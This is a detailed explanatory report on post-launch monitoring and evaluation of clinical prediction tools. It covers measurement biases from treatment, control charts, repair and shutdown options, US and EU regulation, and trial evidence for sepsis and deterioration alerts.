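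Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, use the term "confounding medical interventions" for actions that prevent a predicted outcome and so distort the model's measured performance. The paper follows their 2025 article with Karandeep Singh, *Challenges in the postmarket surveillance of clinical prediction models*. They altered the data for a published model as if clinicians had treated more of the flagged patients and prevented some of the outcomes. The model's predictions stayed the same, but its measured AUROC dropped significantly as treatment became more frequent and effective. In a separate simulation, alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. Measured sensitivity was then off by about 40% of its true value, and positive predictive value by about 65%.

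They also propose a correction, which adds the prevented deteriorations back. In counts of patients, it works like this:

corrected sensitivity = 1 − unflagged deteriorations / (observed deteriorations + prevented deteriorations)

In the example, that is 1 − 40 / (70 + 30), or 60%. The corrected PPV is (30 + 30) / 400, or 15%.

The hospital can't observe the 30 prevented deteriorations, so it has to estimate them from how many more patients get the treatment and how well the treatment works. Suppose staff treated 200 of every 2,000 patients before launch and treat 500 now, and the treatment prevents a deterioration in one in ten of the patients who get it. It then prevents 50 deteriorations instead of 20, a gain of 30.

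The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the treatment really helps one patient in 20, it prevents 15 additional deteriorations and the true sensitivity is 53%. Doctors treat sicker patients more often, which makes the effect hard to estimate from records, and no test can confirm that the analysts allowed for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also handles only one prediction per patient or visit and assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts. It therefore doesn't yet suit a system that rescores every patient every 15 minutes and shows the scores on a screen that any nurse can open.

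The share of unflagged patients who deteriorate needs no correction if the alerts don't change those patients' care, because it is then the same with or without the system (here 40 of 1,600, or 2.5%). A hospital can plot that share every month. A rise could mean that the model is missing more people or that patients in general are sicker, so it is a reason to read patients' charts before concluding that the model has got worse.

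Stable accuracy isn't proof of safety either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies models that harm patients after launch but still rank them well. For example, a hospital short of intensive-care beds might use a score to decide who is unlikely to survive, and give the beds to others. More of the low-priority patients would then die because they did not get a bed, and the score would look accurate. The paper also concludes that when a model ranks patients less accurately after launch, this can be a sign of benefit, which fits the example of the 2,000 patients.

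### When alerts confirm themselves

Sepsis alerts can bias the figures in the opposite direction, because they can prompt clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that count as signs of infection under Sepsis-3.

In the first section's hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 30 have sepsis, and the system flags 115 people, 18 of them correctly. Suppose that ten of the 97 wrongly flagged patients have organ trouble from another cause, such as dehydration, and staff respond to the alert with cultures and antibiotics. All ten now meet the definition of sepsis. The records therefore contain 40 cases, 28 of them flagged, so measured sensitivity rises from 60% to 70% and PPV from 16% to 24%, although the system has found no more true cases and ten people have received antibiotics they didn't need.

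The jump from 30 recorded cases to 40 is a warning sign. Wong and colleagues found no such jump after the switch to the second Epic model. Their finding is stronger evidence about replacing a model than about installing a first one, because the four health systems already had sepsis alerts and changed only the model behind them.

A steady rate doesn't rule the problem out, because alerts might create ten false cases and prevent ten real ones, leaving the total at 30. To tell false cases from real ones, clinicians have to read a sample of the charts and judge whether each patient had an infection, without knowing whether the system raised an alert.

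### What each kind of monitoring costs

No single method finds every fault, and the most informative ones take the most staff time or carry the most risk for patients.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and alert rates | Broken feeds, surges, sudden changes in patients | A stable number of alerts for the wrong patients | Low once automated |
| Control charts of outcomes | Slow changes in accuracy or calibration | Changes that treatment hides or imitates | Delay until outcomes are known |
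| Chart review of unflagged patients | Illness that nobody tested for or treated | Rare misses, unless the sample is large | Clinicians' time |
| Withholding some alerts at random | True accuracy while the system is live | Small changes, unless many patients take part | Possible harm to patients |

#### Inputs and alerts

Software can check every day how many patients lack a pulse or blood count, whether the typical result of a laboratory test has changed, and what share of patients trigger an alert. For example, if the average oxygen saturation on a ward drops from 96% to 0.96%, someone has changed the units. None of these checks depends on patient outcomes, so the results are available the next morning and treatment can't distort the checks on inputs.

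A control chart helps staff distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. It plots a measure over time between two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average. Suppose a hospital has 400 patients and 9% of them have an alert on a normal day. The limits are then

9% ± 3 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 400),

or about 5% and 13%. With the 275 patients that it might have had two weeks into the pandemic, the upper limit would be 14%. A hospital that followed the average of the 24 would have crossed it in the week that began 14 days after its first case, when 15% of patients had alerts. That is about a week before Michigan acted on its nurses' complaints.

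Chance alone would take a daily measure outside these limits about once a year. A hospital that charts 20 measures can expect a false signal every two or three weeks, so it should chart only a few that matter. It should also base the limits on how much its own measures have varied in the past, because the formula assumes that alerts are unrelated, and a patient who triggers one on Monday often triggers another on Tuesday.

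Nurses' complaints and a sudden change in how often they override the system are also warning signs, because they can reveal a fault that nobody thought to track.

#### Outcomes

Accuracy takes longer to measure, because the hospital has to wait for the patients' outcomes. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a "canary". For example, if a model predicts survival at 30 days, the hospital could track how well it predicts survival at five days.

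An ordinary control chart is poor at detecting a small, lasting change. Suppose a model predicts 30 deteriorations a month and about 36 happen. The chart's upper limit is roughly 30 + 3√30, or 46, and most months would stay below it. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total instead. Each month the hospital takes the excess over 30, subtracts 3 to allow for chance, and adds the result to the total, which can't go below zero. With 36 deteriorations a month, the total grows by about 3 each time and passes an alarm level of 20 in the seventh month.

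Treatment interferes with monitoring as well. If a hospital's alerts prevent deteriorations, fewer patients will deteriorate than the model predicts, and the model will appear to overestimate risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem. Ansari and colleagues report that a CUSUM procedure Feng's group designed for it became less effective in simulations as clinicians trusted the model more, which is when the distortion is greatest. The procedure also detects changes in performance without estimating their size.

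#### Charts of unflagged patients

Reading a random sample of unflagged patients' charts is the only method in the table that can find illness the staff never recognised. At ten minutes a chart, the sample of 300 recommended for the test before launch takes one reader 50 hours. A hospital can manage that once or twice a year, which is too seldom to detect a fault within a week. To find more missed cases in the same hours, the hospital can add charts of patients who died, went to intensive care without an alert or came back within a few days. It has to report these separately from the random sample, because including them in it would make the miss rate look far too high.

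#### Withholding alerts at random

The most direct solution is to keep computing every patient's score but hide the alerts for a randomly chosen few. Alerts can't influence the care of these patients, so their outcomes show how well the model predicts.

The objection to hiding alerts is that some of the patients affected will come to harm. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example hides alerts for one patient in ten and wants to measure sensitivity to within 10 percentage points. The hospital needs about 92 deteriorations in the hidden group, which takes about 1,840 hidden patients out of 18,400. The model would have flagged 55 of the 92, and early treatment would have saved about 28. Ansari and colleagues add that the objection grows stronger once clinicians rely on the tool as part of standard care, since hiding an alert may then unfairly reduce the attention a patient gets.

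A defender of the practice can reply that the figure of 28 depends on the alerts working, and most hospitals haven't shown that theirs do. If the alerts achieve nothing, hiding them does no harm and frees staff for other patients. Patients whose alerts are hidden still have their nurses and their routine early-warning scores. The alternative is to expose every patient to a system whose error rate nobody knows.

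This reply is persuasive at launch or after a major change, when the benefit is uncertain, but weak once there is good evidence of benefit. A hospital could then hide only alerts for scores just above the threshold, where each patient has the least to lose. That would show whether the threshold is still in the right place, though it wouldn't measure the model's overall sensitivity. Whatever design it chooses, the hospital should get ethical approval, set an end date and let clinicians see a hidden score if they are worried about a patient.

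### Choosing a repair

Once monitoring turns up a problem, the hospital should find the cause before it changes the model.

| Response | When it fits | What to check first | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the data feed | An input is missing or its meaning has changed | Scores recomputed with the right values | IT staff, with a clinician |
| Change the threshold | Patients are in the right order but alerts are too many or too few | Alerts and missed cases at the new threshold | Clinical committee, with the response team |
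| Recalibrate | Patients are in the right order but the risks are wrong | Whether treatment explains the gap | Clinical committee and model developer |
| Retrain | The ordering has worsened | Results on new patients in a silent test | Clinical committee and model developer |
| Replace | Another score does better | Both scores on the same patients | Clinical committee and hospital leadership |
| Switch off | Alerts do more harm than good, or nobody can tell | That staff know what to do without them | On-call clinical lead at first, then the committee |

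Fixing a broken data feed comes before other repairs because they can hide the fault. If a blood pressure feed breaks and the hospital retrains the model on the faulty data, the model will learn to rank patients without using blood pressure, and its rankings will go wrong again when the feed is fixed.

Recalibration usually adjusts the predicted risks with two numbers:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

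If the slope b is 1 and the intercept a doubles everyone's odds, a predicted risk of 5% becomes 9.5%. As long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so recalibration can't fix a model that ranks them badly.

Recalibration can do harm when the model is working. Suppose patients with a certain score have a 15% risk of deteriorating, and early treatment after an alert cuts it to 7.5%. The hospital sees 7.5% in its records and recalibrates the model to match. If the alert threshold is 10%, similar patients no longer trigger an alert or get early treatment, and 15% of them deteriorate. The next recalibration would bring the alerts back. Retraining on the same records can cause the same problem, because the new model learns that patients with these signs tend to do well. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe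 such loops as an under-recognised threat.

*Against reflexive recalibration* recommends that users investigate the cause of miscalibration before recalibrating a model. In one example, a model overestimated the risk of delirium among intensive-care patients in several countries. Differences in admission policies and sedation practices could explain the error. A hospital could recalibrate the model for its own sedation practice, but it would have to do so again whenever that practice changed.

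Some hospitals may want fixed triggers for this work. The sample plan in *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, has a quarterly review and calls for revalidation if the outcome's frequency changes by more than 10% or the AUROC drops below 0.72. Fixed triggers are useful because staff have to act when one is met. But a quarterly review might not have caught the 2020 surge until long after the nurses complained, and successful treatment can lower a measured AUROC. A hospital therefore also needs daily checks, and meeting a trigger should start an investigation but not determine its result.

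When a hospital replaces a model, it can keep the old one running silently, as the four health systems did with Epic's first version. The hospital can then switch back, provided the vendor still supports the old model.

### Switching a system off

Michigan's pause in 2020 is a documented but temporary withdrawal. The hospital was using alerts from the same model again by the time it moved to version 2 in 2024. A hospital that depends on its alerts, as Michigan did by then, will find it hard to withdraw a faulty system, so it should plan for withdrawal before launch.

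The plan has to name one person on every shift who can stop the alerts. In a 2024 survey of US hospitals by the federal health department's technology office, 74% of those using predictive AI said more than one group was accountable for evaluating it. Committees or task forces were accountable at 66%, department leaders at 60% and IT staff at 41% (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Several groups may catch more faults than one, but a committee that meets monthly can't respond when a data feed breaks overnight.

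Staff must also know that the system is off, because they may otherwise take the absence of alerts to mean that every patient is stable. The hospital should put a notice on the screen, tell each shift, and return to a method that doesn't depend on the faulty tool. For early warning, it can use NEWS, which nurses can calculate by hand if the record system has failed. In the emergency department, nurses can assign ESI levels without the tool's recommendation, as long as they still practise doing so. The rapid-response team may have to visit wards that it used to monitor remotely.

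Staff should also recheck patients who arrived shortly before the system was switched off. If a feed has been wrong since Friday, this means everyone the system has ranked low since then who is still in the hospital or the waiting room.

Stopping the alerts but letting the model run silently is usually best, because the hospital can then see when the scores return to normal and test the repair on new patients. The hospital can also pause only part of the system. During a viral outbreak, for example, it might check that patients with a positive virus test have another form of monitoring, then stop sepsis alerts for them and keep the alerts for everyone else.

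### How many US hospitals check their models

The most cited figures come from a 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Paige Nong and colleagues, which used 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those that did, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, MedTech Dive reports.

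Chang and colleagues' figures are newer and cover both years. The percentages below are for hospitals that used predictive AI.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy for at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Checked accuracy for all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Checked bias for at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Checked bias for all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored at least a few models after launch | Not asked | 79% |
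| Monitored all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

Nong's figures for 2023 are much lower than the 80% and 73% in the first column, but close to the shares that checked all or most of their models. The two studies probably counted partial checking differently.

The trend is encouraging, though 42% of the hospitals did not report monitoring most of their models after launch. In 2024, 18% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital monitored any, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about its health IT. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded. The published figures also don't show how good the checks were, since a yearly look at the AUROC and a daily control chart could both count as monitoring.

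Small, rural or independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI and less likely to report local evaluation. They often have the fewest analysts, and a vendor's average performance figure is least informative about them if academic centres supplied most of the test data.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems among its high-risk uses. The main duties that follow from this listing were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date for Annex III systems as December 2, 2027.

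AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety law has until August 2, 2028 to comply, which is also the planned date for full roll-out in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. This later date may apply to software that counts as a medical device, including early-warning scores for ward patients, which are not obviously "emergency triage". A hospital should ask the vendor in writing which category its product falls into.

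Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that the system endangers health, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain these articles and the rules for classifying high-risk systems.

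A hospital must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health, to the provider immediately, and then to the authorities. Article 73 generally gives the provider 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, or ten if someone has died. For medical devices, harm to health is reported mainly under the existing rules on device incidents.

These duties depend on someone noticing the error. Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that regular reporting in the United States does not cover problems such as worse performance for one group. The same difficulty will arise in Europe. If a nurse accepts a rank that is too low and the patient dies hours later, the record may show only that the patient got worse while waiting.

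### The US position on urgent alerts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as medical devices and leaves the rest alone. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to replace a version only three weeks older, explains where the agency draws the line. The guidance is not binding. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets four criteria in US law:

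1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory devices, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets them review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it.

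Routine vital signs taken at separate times generally don't count as a pattern on their own, but repeated or continuous measurements can. A calculator that adds up a NEWS from one set of readings therefore probably meets the first criterion, and a nurse can check the sum. A model that analyses a continuous heart tracing does not meet the criterion.

FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third criterion. The agency has since removed most of that language, but the National Law Review notes that at least one such statement remains, perhaps by oversight. Mondaq's legal summary, *A Relaxing 2026*, explains that urgency is now mainly a factor under the fourth criterion. Clinicians who have little time to consider other information are more prone to automation bias, so the agency is more likely to treat software for urgent decisions as a device.

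Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the guidance's example of software that predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours, which remains a device. The CITI Program, a research-training organisation, lists time-critical sepsis and stroke alerts among the functions that FDA clearly treats as devices. A vendor of urgent sepsis alerts should therefore assume that FDA will regulate its product unless the agency has told it otherwise. Triage software that advises patients directly can't use the exemption, which covers only recommendations to health professionals.

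An AI system regulated as a device won't necessarily be monitored after sale. FDA can order a manufacturer to study some devices under section 522 of the same law, but its authority and resources for this are limited, according to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025). *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved health AI models came with a plan for surveillance after deployment. A hospital that wants the vendor to share monitoring data, announce updates and help investigate a missed patient should therefore put those duties in the contract.

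## Measuring whether patients do better

A system can rank patients accurately without making any of them better off. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the system flags 60 of them. Staff are already treating 40 of those, and for another 5 the alert comes too late to help. That leaves 15 alerts that could help. Staff act on 10 of them, and the other 5 go unread or arrive when no nurse or bed is free. If earlier treatment saves one patient in ten, the 60 correct alerts lead to one life saved.

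A new model that flagged 80 of the 100, with the same losses at each later step, would save about 1.3 lives. Getting staff to act on all 15 useful alerts from the old model would save 1.5. A hospital may therefore save more lives by hiring a nurse to act on alerts than by buying a new model.

Few systems have been tested to see whether they help patients. The editorial *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* notes that most medical AI never gets past development or testing on old records, and that few of the models tested in randomized trials have shown a meaningful benefit.

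### Ways to make the comparison

The simplest design compares patients before and after the launch, but other things change over that period too. A hospital that buys a sepsis alert usually trains its staff in sepsis at the same time, and winter patients differ from summer patients. Hospitals also tend to act after a bad year, and a bad year is often followed by a more ordinary one even if the hospital changes nothing.

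In a stepped rollout, wards or hospitals start using the system at different times, ideally in random order. Analysts can then compare places that have the system with places that don't yet, which helps separate its effect from changes that affect everyone. But most of the patients ranked by the system come from the later months, so the result depends on how well the analysis accounts for time.

A hospital can also compare patients on either side of the alert threshold. Kaiser Permanente's deterioration alert appears at a predicted risk of 8%. Patients at 7.9% and 8.1% are almost equally ill, so a sudden drop in deaths at 8% would probably be due to the alert. The comparison requires many patients near the threshold. If 8% of them die, 1,000 patients on each side give a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so a fall from 8% to 6% could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't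 measure the alert's effect on patients far above the threshold. When the model rescores everyone hourly, a patient at 7.9% at noon may trigger an alert at one o'clock, which makes the two groups' care more alike.

Randomized trials deal best with differences between patients, but they have other problems. If a trial randomizes individual patients, the same nurses look after both groups and may apply what they learn from the alerts to everyone. If it randomizes wards, patients move between them. Leisman, Deng and colleagues, in *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, switched the allocation every seven days for a year at a single hospital. That is easy to organise, but staff can work out the schedule and some patients stay longer than a week.

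Deaths are rare enough that trials that measure them have to be very large. The biggest sepsis trial described below needed 65,250 patients to detect a fall in hospital deaths from 3.13% to 2.46%. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would need more than three years to enroll that many.

### An AI triage tool in three emergency departments

In 2025, Taylor, Chmura and colleagues published a before-and-after study of the triage tool that recommends a level from 1 to 5. The study covered three emergency departments in one US health system, for 180 days before and 180 days after each launch. Levin and colleagues later used the same data to estimate the tool's financial value and reported the main results.

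| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a triage level | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The counts for levels 1 and 2 are the total minus the counts for the other levels. After adjusting for differences between the periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the tool. Nurses made the final decision on every patient's level, so this is the combined effect of the tool and the nurses.

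The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed, while the departments saw almost 8,000 more visits. If most of the extra visitors had minor problems, the share at levels 4 and 5 would have risen and the median stay would have shortened even if the software had no effect. This could easily have happened, because the first launch was in May 2021. Its "before" period was a pandemic winter, when many people avoided hospitals, and its "after" period was the following summer and autumn.

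Levin and colleagues write that the gain in efficiency made room for the additional visits, but it can account for only some of them. Visits rose by 9.6%, and a stay that is 5% shorter makes room for only about 5% more patients. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between the periods may have contributed to the results.

A hospital also can't tell from patient flow whether the shift to lower levels was safe. It has to check whether nurses put as many critically ill patients at levels 1 and 2 after the launch as before, and what happened to the additional patients at levels 4 and 5. The check should include people who left early. Levin and colleagues' financial analysis excluded 3,925 visits by patients who left before staff had decided where they would go next.

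Several of the researchers have an interest in the result. The financial paper, which Taylor co-wrote, lists affiliations with Levin's employer, Danaher, and another diagnostics company, Radiometer. Levin also led an earlier study of machine-learned triage that the tool draws on. Hospitals have a financial interest too. The paper estimates that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, but by only $0.9 million if each additional visit costs as much as the average one. The larger gain would give a hospital a strong reason to keep the tool even if it made no patient safer.

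### Randomized trials of sepsis alerts

In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomized 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland. For one group, an early-warning flag appeared in the record and the emergency department's pharmacist got a notification. The other group received standard care. Patients in the first group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the second. They spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the second group.

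The flag came from the first Epic Sepsis Model, which ranked patients poorly in most independent tests. A weak model can still be useful if someone is ready to act on its alerts. But the trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so the pharmacist may account for most of the benefit.

The trial didn't establish that the alert saves lives, although Case Western Reserve University announced that it showed better survival. A patient who goes home on day 4 scores 24 days and one who goes home on day 6 scores 22, so earlier discharges alone could produce the whole difference in the medians. The trial was also small and took place at a single hospital.

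A trial in Thailand shows that alerts can add little where staff are already quick. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that the trial randomized groups of patients at one hospital and analysed 574 with sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.93. With its alerts, 68.4% of patients got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without them, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. In Cleveland, where the model was much worse and usual care was slower, the median fell by about 42 minutes.

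#### SCREEN

The largest trial, SCREEN, ran on the wards of five hospitals in Saudi Arabia from October 2019 to July 2021. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) set out the plan, and the results appeared in *JAMA* in 2025. The alert used a simple rule instead of machine learning. It fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

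Software computed the alerts on every ward from the start but hid them. The researchers then revealed them to one group of wards after another, in random order. They classed patients by the ward that first admitted them, which keeps later transfers from biasing the comparison. Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 patients.

| Outcome | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% CI) |
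|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| Emergency call for a cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |

The first two ratios compare risks and the other three compare odds, which makes little difference for outcomes this rare. *C. difficile* is a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment.

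Almost the same share of patients died with and without the alerts, and the 15% reduction appears only after adjustment. Adjusting was reasonable because wards got the alerts as the pandemic was growing. Patients on wards with visible alerts were more likely to have weakened immune systems, and 11.8% of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the other patients. Without the alerts, mortality might well have risen. But the estimate depends on how well a statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from the effect of the pandemic.

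The recorded changes in care seem too small to explain the benefit. An adjusted ratio of 0.85 implies that the alerts prevented about 165 deaths. Among the 4,299 patients with a visible alert, 14.4% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those whose alert was hidden, or about 330 more patients. New antibiotics were given at some point in the ward stay to 80.8%, compared with 72.2%, or about 370 more patients. Even if no patient was counted in both increases, the alerts would have to have prevented one death for about every four patients whose treatment changed, which is hard to believe. Closer observation and faster treatment, which these figures don't capture, may also have helped.

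The increases in dialysis, cardiac-arrest calls and *C. difficile* depend on the same adjustment as the fall in deaths, so they are no more certain, but a hospital that accepts the benefit has the same reason to accept the harms. SCREEN is still the best available evidence that sepsis alerts reduce deaths, and it makes a modest benefit more likely than not. It gives no reason to prefer a complicated model over a rule based on three signs.

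### Comparing answered alerts with unanswered ones

Adams and colleagues' 2022 study of TREWS is probably the best-known evidence that a machine-learned alert saves lives. TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and clinicians could confirm or dismiss its alerts. The main analysis covered the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone ordered antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

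This comparison is between patients whose alerts clinicians quickly agreed with and patients whose alerts they dismissed or left for later. All of these patients had an alert, so the comparison can't measure the effect of having the system. The two groups also differ in ways that affect survival, since clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert when the patient lacked the usual symptoms or had another severe illness.

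Suppose that confirming an alert has no effect. Patients with straightforward sepsis have a 10% risk of death, and patients with sepsis plus another serious illness have a 30% risk. If 80% of the confirmed group and 60% of the other group are straightforward cases, mortality will be 14% in the confirmed group and 18% in the other. The system would seem to have cut mortality by four percentage points.

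Adjusting for how ill the patients were removes some of this difference, but it doesn't remove the effect of what the doctor already suspected, which was also a problem with Henry and colleagues' antibiotic times. It also doesn't account for how busy the ward was. A nurse with too many patients may be late answering the alert and late with everything else. The 3.3 points are therefore a rough upper limit on the benefit of responding promptly, and can't be used to estimate how many people would have died without TREWS. To estimate that, the hospitals would have had to compare all flagged patients with similar patients whose alerts stayed hidden.

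Later accounts have overstated the study's strength. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a prospective multisite trial that showed reduced mortality. It was prospective and had many sites, but the researchers did not assign which patients would have their alerts answered.

### COMPOSER's missing deaths

The study of COMPOSER, a deep-learning model, avoids that mistake by counting every patient with sepsis at two San Diego emergency departments, whether or not anyone answered the alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares 5,065 patients from the 705 days before launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. The researchers report a larger reduction, of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), because their statistical model predicted that mortality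 would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. More than half of the reported reduction therefore depends on that forecast. The forecast is reasonable, since the period after launch ran from December to April and sepsis is often deadlier in winter. However, the study had no emergency department without COMPOSER to check it against.

The rise in sepsis cases is also a problem. The departments recorded 7.2 a day before launch and 7.9 a day afterwards, an increase of 11%. An alert can add cases by prompting the cultures and antibiotics that the study's label requires. At the old rate, there would have been about 1,042 cases in the second period instead of 1,152. If the other 110 were mild cases that would not have been labelled before launch, and none of those patients died, the 109 deaths would amount to 10.5% of the remaining 1,042 cases, and the reduction would disappear.

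This is a worst case, because more infections in winter could explain the extra patients, and the two groups were similar in age, other illnesses and degree of organ dysfunction. But a hospital can guard against the problem by reporting deaths among all emergency patients, or among everyone above a fixed score, because the alert can't change who belongs to those groups.

The estimated benefit also looks large for the change in care. The estimate implies that 22 lives were saved in five months, but only about 58 more patients than expected received the full set of recommended sepsis treatment, an increase of 5.0 percentage points. To explain the estimate, that treatment would have to have saved more than a third of them. And mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

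### Why reviews of sepsis alerts disagree

*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pooled 36 studies and estimated that alerts reduce the risk of death by 29% and machine-learned alerts reduce it by 44%. Only six of the studies were randomized. The reviewers used the results of the other 30 as their starting estimate and updated it with the six trials. If the non-randomized studies share the biases described above, the pooled estimate is biased too, however narrow its interval.

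Reviewers who gave more weight to study quality were less convinced that alerts help patients. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments* (2020) found no high-quality study that showed a difference in mortality. It also found that the effect of alerts was hard to separate from that of the response teams and standard orders introduced with them. A review for AHRQ concluded that the evidence did not show that these tools reduce deaths or length of stay in adults. SCREEN's 15% is smaller than the pooled estimate and comes from a much larger randomized comparison than any in the earlier reviews.

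### Trials of deterioration alerts

The most striking result for any early-warning score comes from CONCERN, which estimates nurses' worry from how they keep records. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomized 74 wards and intensive-care units at four US hospitals so that staff on half of them could see the score. Across 60,893 hospital stays, 181 patients died in the group with the score and 265 in the group without it. NEJM Journal Watch gives the rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

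After adjustment, the hazard of death was 36% lower (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%) and stays were about 9% shorter. Unplanned moves to intensive care were 25% more common. This increase could mean the system works, because staff who notice a problem earlier may move the patient sooner.

But it also affects how the trial counted deaths. The trial analysed each stay only up to the patient's first adverse event, and the 181 and 265 are the patients whose first event was death. Suppose a patient would have died suddenly on an ordinary ward, but the score prompts staff to move them to intensive care, where they die two days later. The trial would record a transfer and no death. More transfers would then reduce recorded deaths, even if just as many people died.

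Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who had an order not to resuscitate, or who had moved to comfort care, before any of the trial's outcomes occurred. Such orders often follow a conversation about how ill the patient is, and a red score could prompt that conversation. Some patients who later died would then have been excluded from the group with the score, while similar patients were still counted in the usual-care group. The group with the score had 133 fewer deaths than the roughly 314 expected at the usual-care death rate. The trial excluded 18,156 stays for various reasons, so a small imbalance among them could account for much of that gap, though there is no evidence that it did.

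Transfers between the two groups add to the uncertainty. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. Nine of the 37 units with the score were intensive-care units, compared with 12 of the 37 without it. A patient who deteriorated on a ward with the score could therefore die in a unit without it. The adjusted analysis accounted for time in intensive care, but the unadjusted rates of 0.55% and 0.95% do not.

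CONCERN is the strongest trial of a machine-learned deterioration score because of its size and random assignment. A hospital considering the score should also ask for the count of all deaths in each group by the unit that first admitted the patient, including deaths after a transfer or an order not to resuscitate. If that count also shows a clear reduction, the case for the score is very good.

#### Kaiser Permanente's alert

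Escobar's study of the Advance Alert Monitor followed its staggered launch at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals between 2016 and 2019. It compared patients who reached the alert threshold after launch with patients whose scores would have reached it before. This is much fairer than comparing answered with unanswered alerts, because it includes every patient above the threshold. Patients were 0.84 times as likely to die within 30 days when the system was running (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

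Hospitals didn't launch the alert in random order, and care may have improved over those years for other reasons. The ratio of 0.97 for patients who never reached the threshold is a partial check on this. If that small fall reflects general progress, the ratio for the alert's own effect is about 0.84 / 0.97, or 0.87. But if general progress helped the sickest patients more than the others, the alert's effect would be smaller, with a ratio closer to 1.

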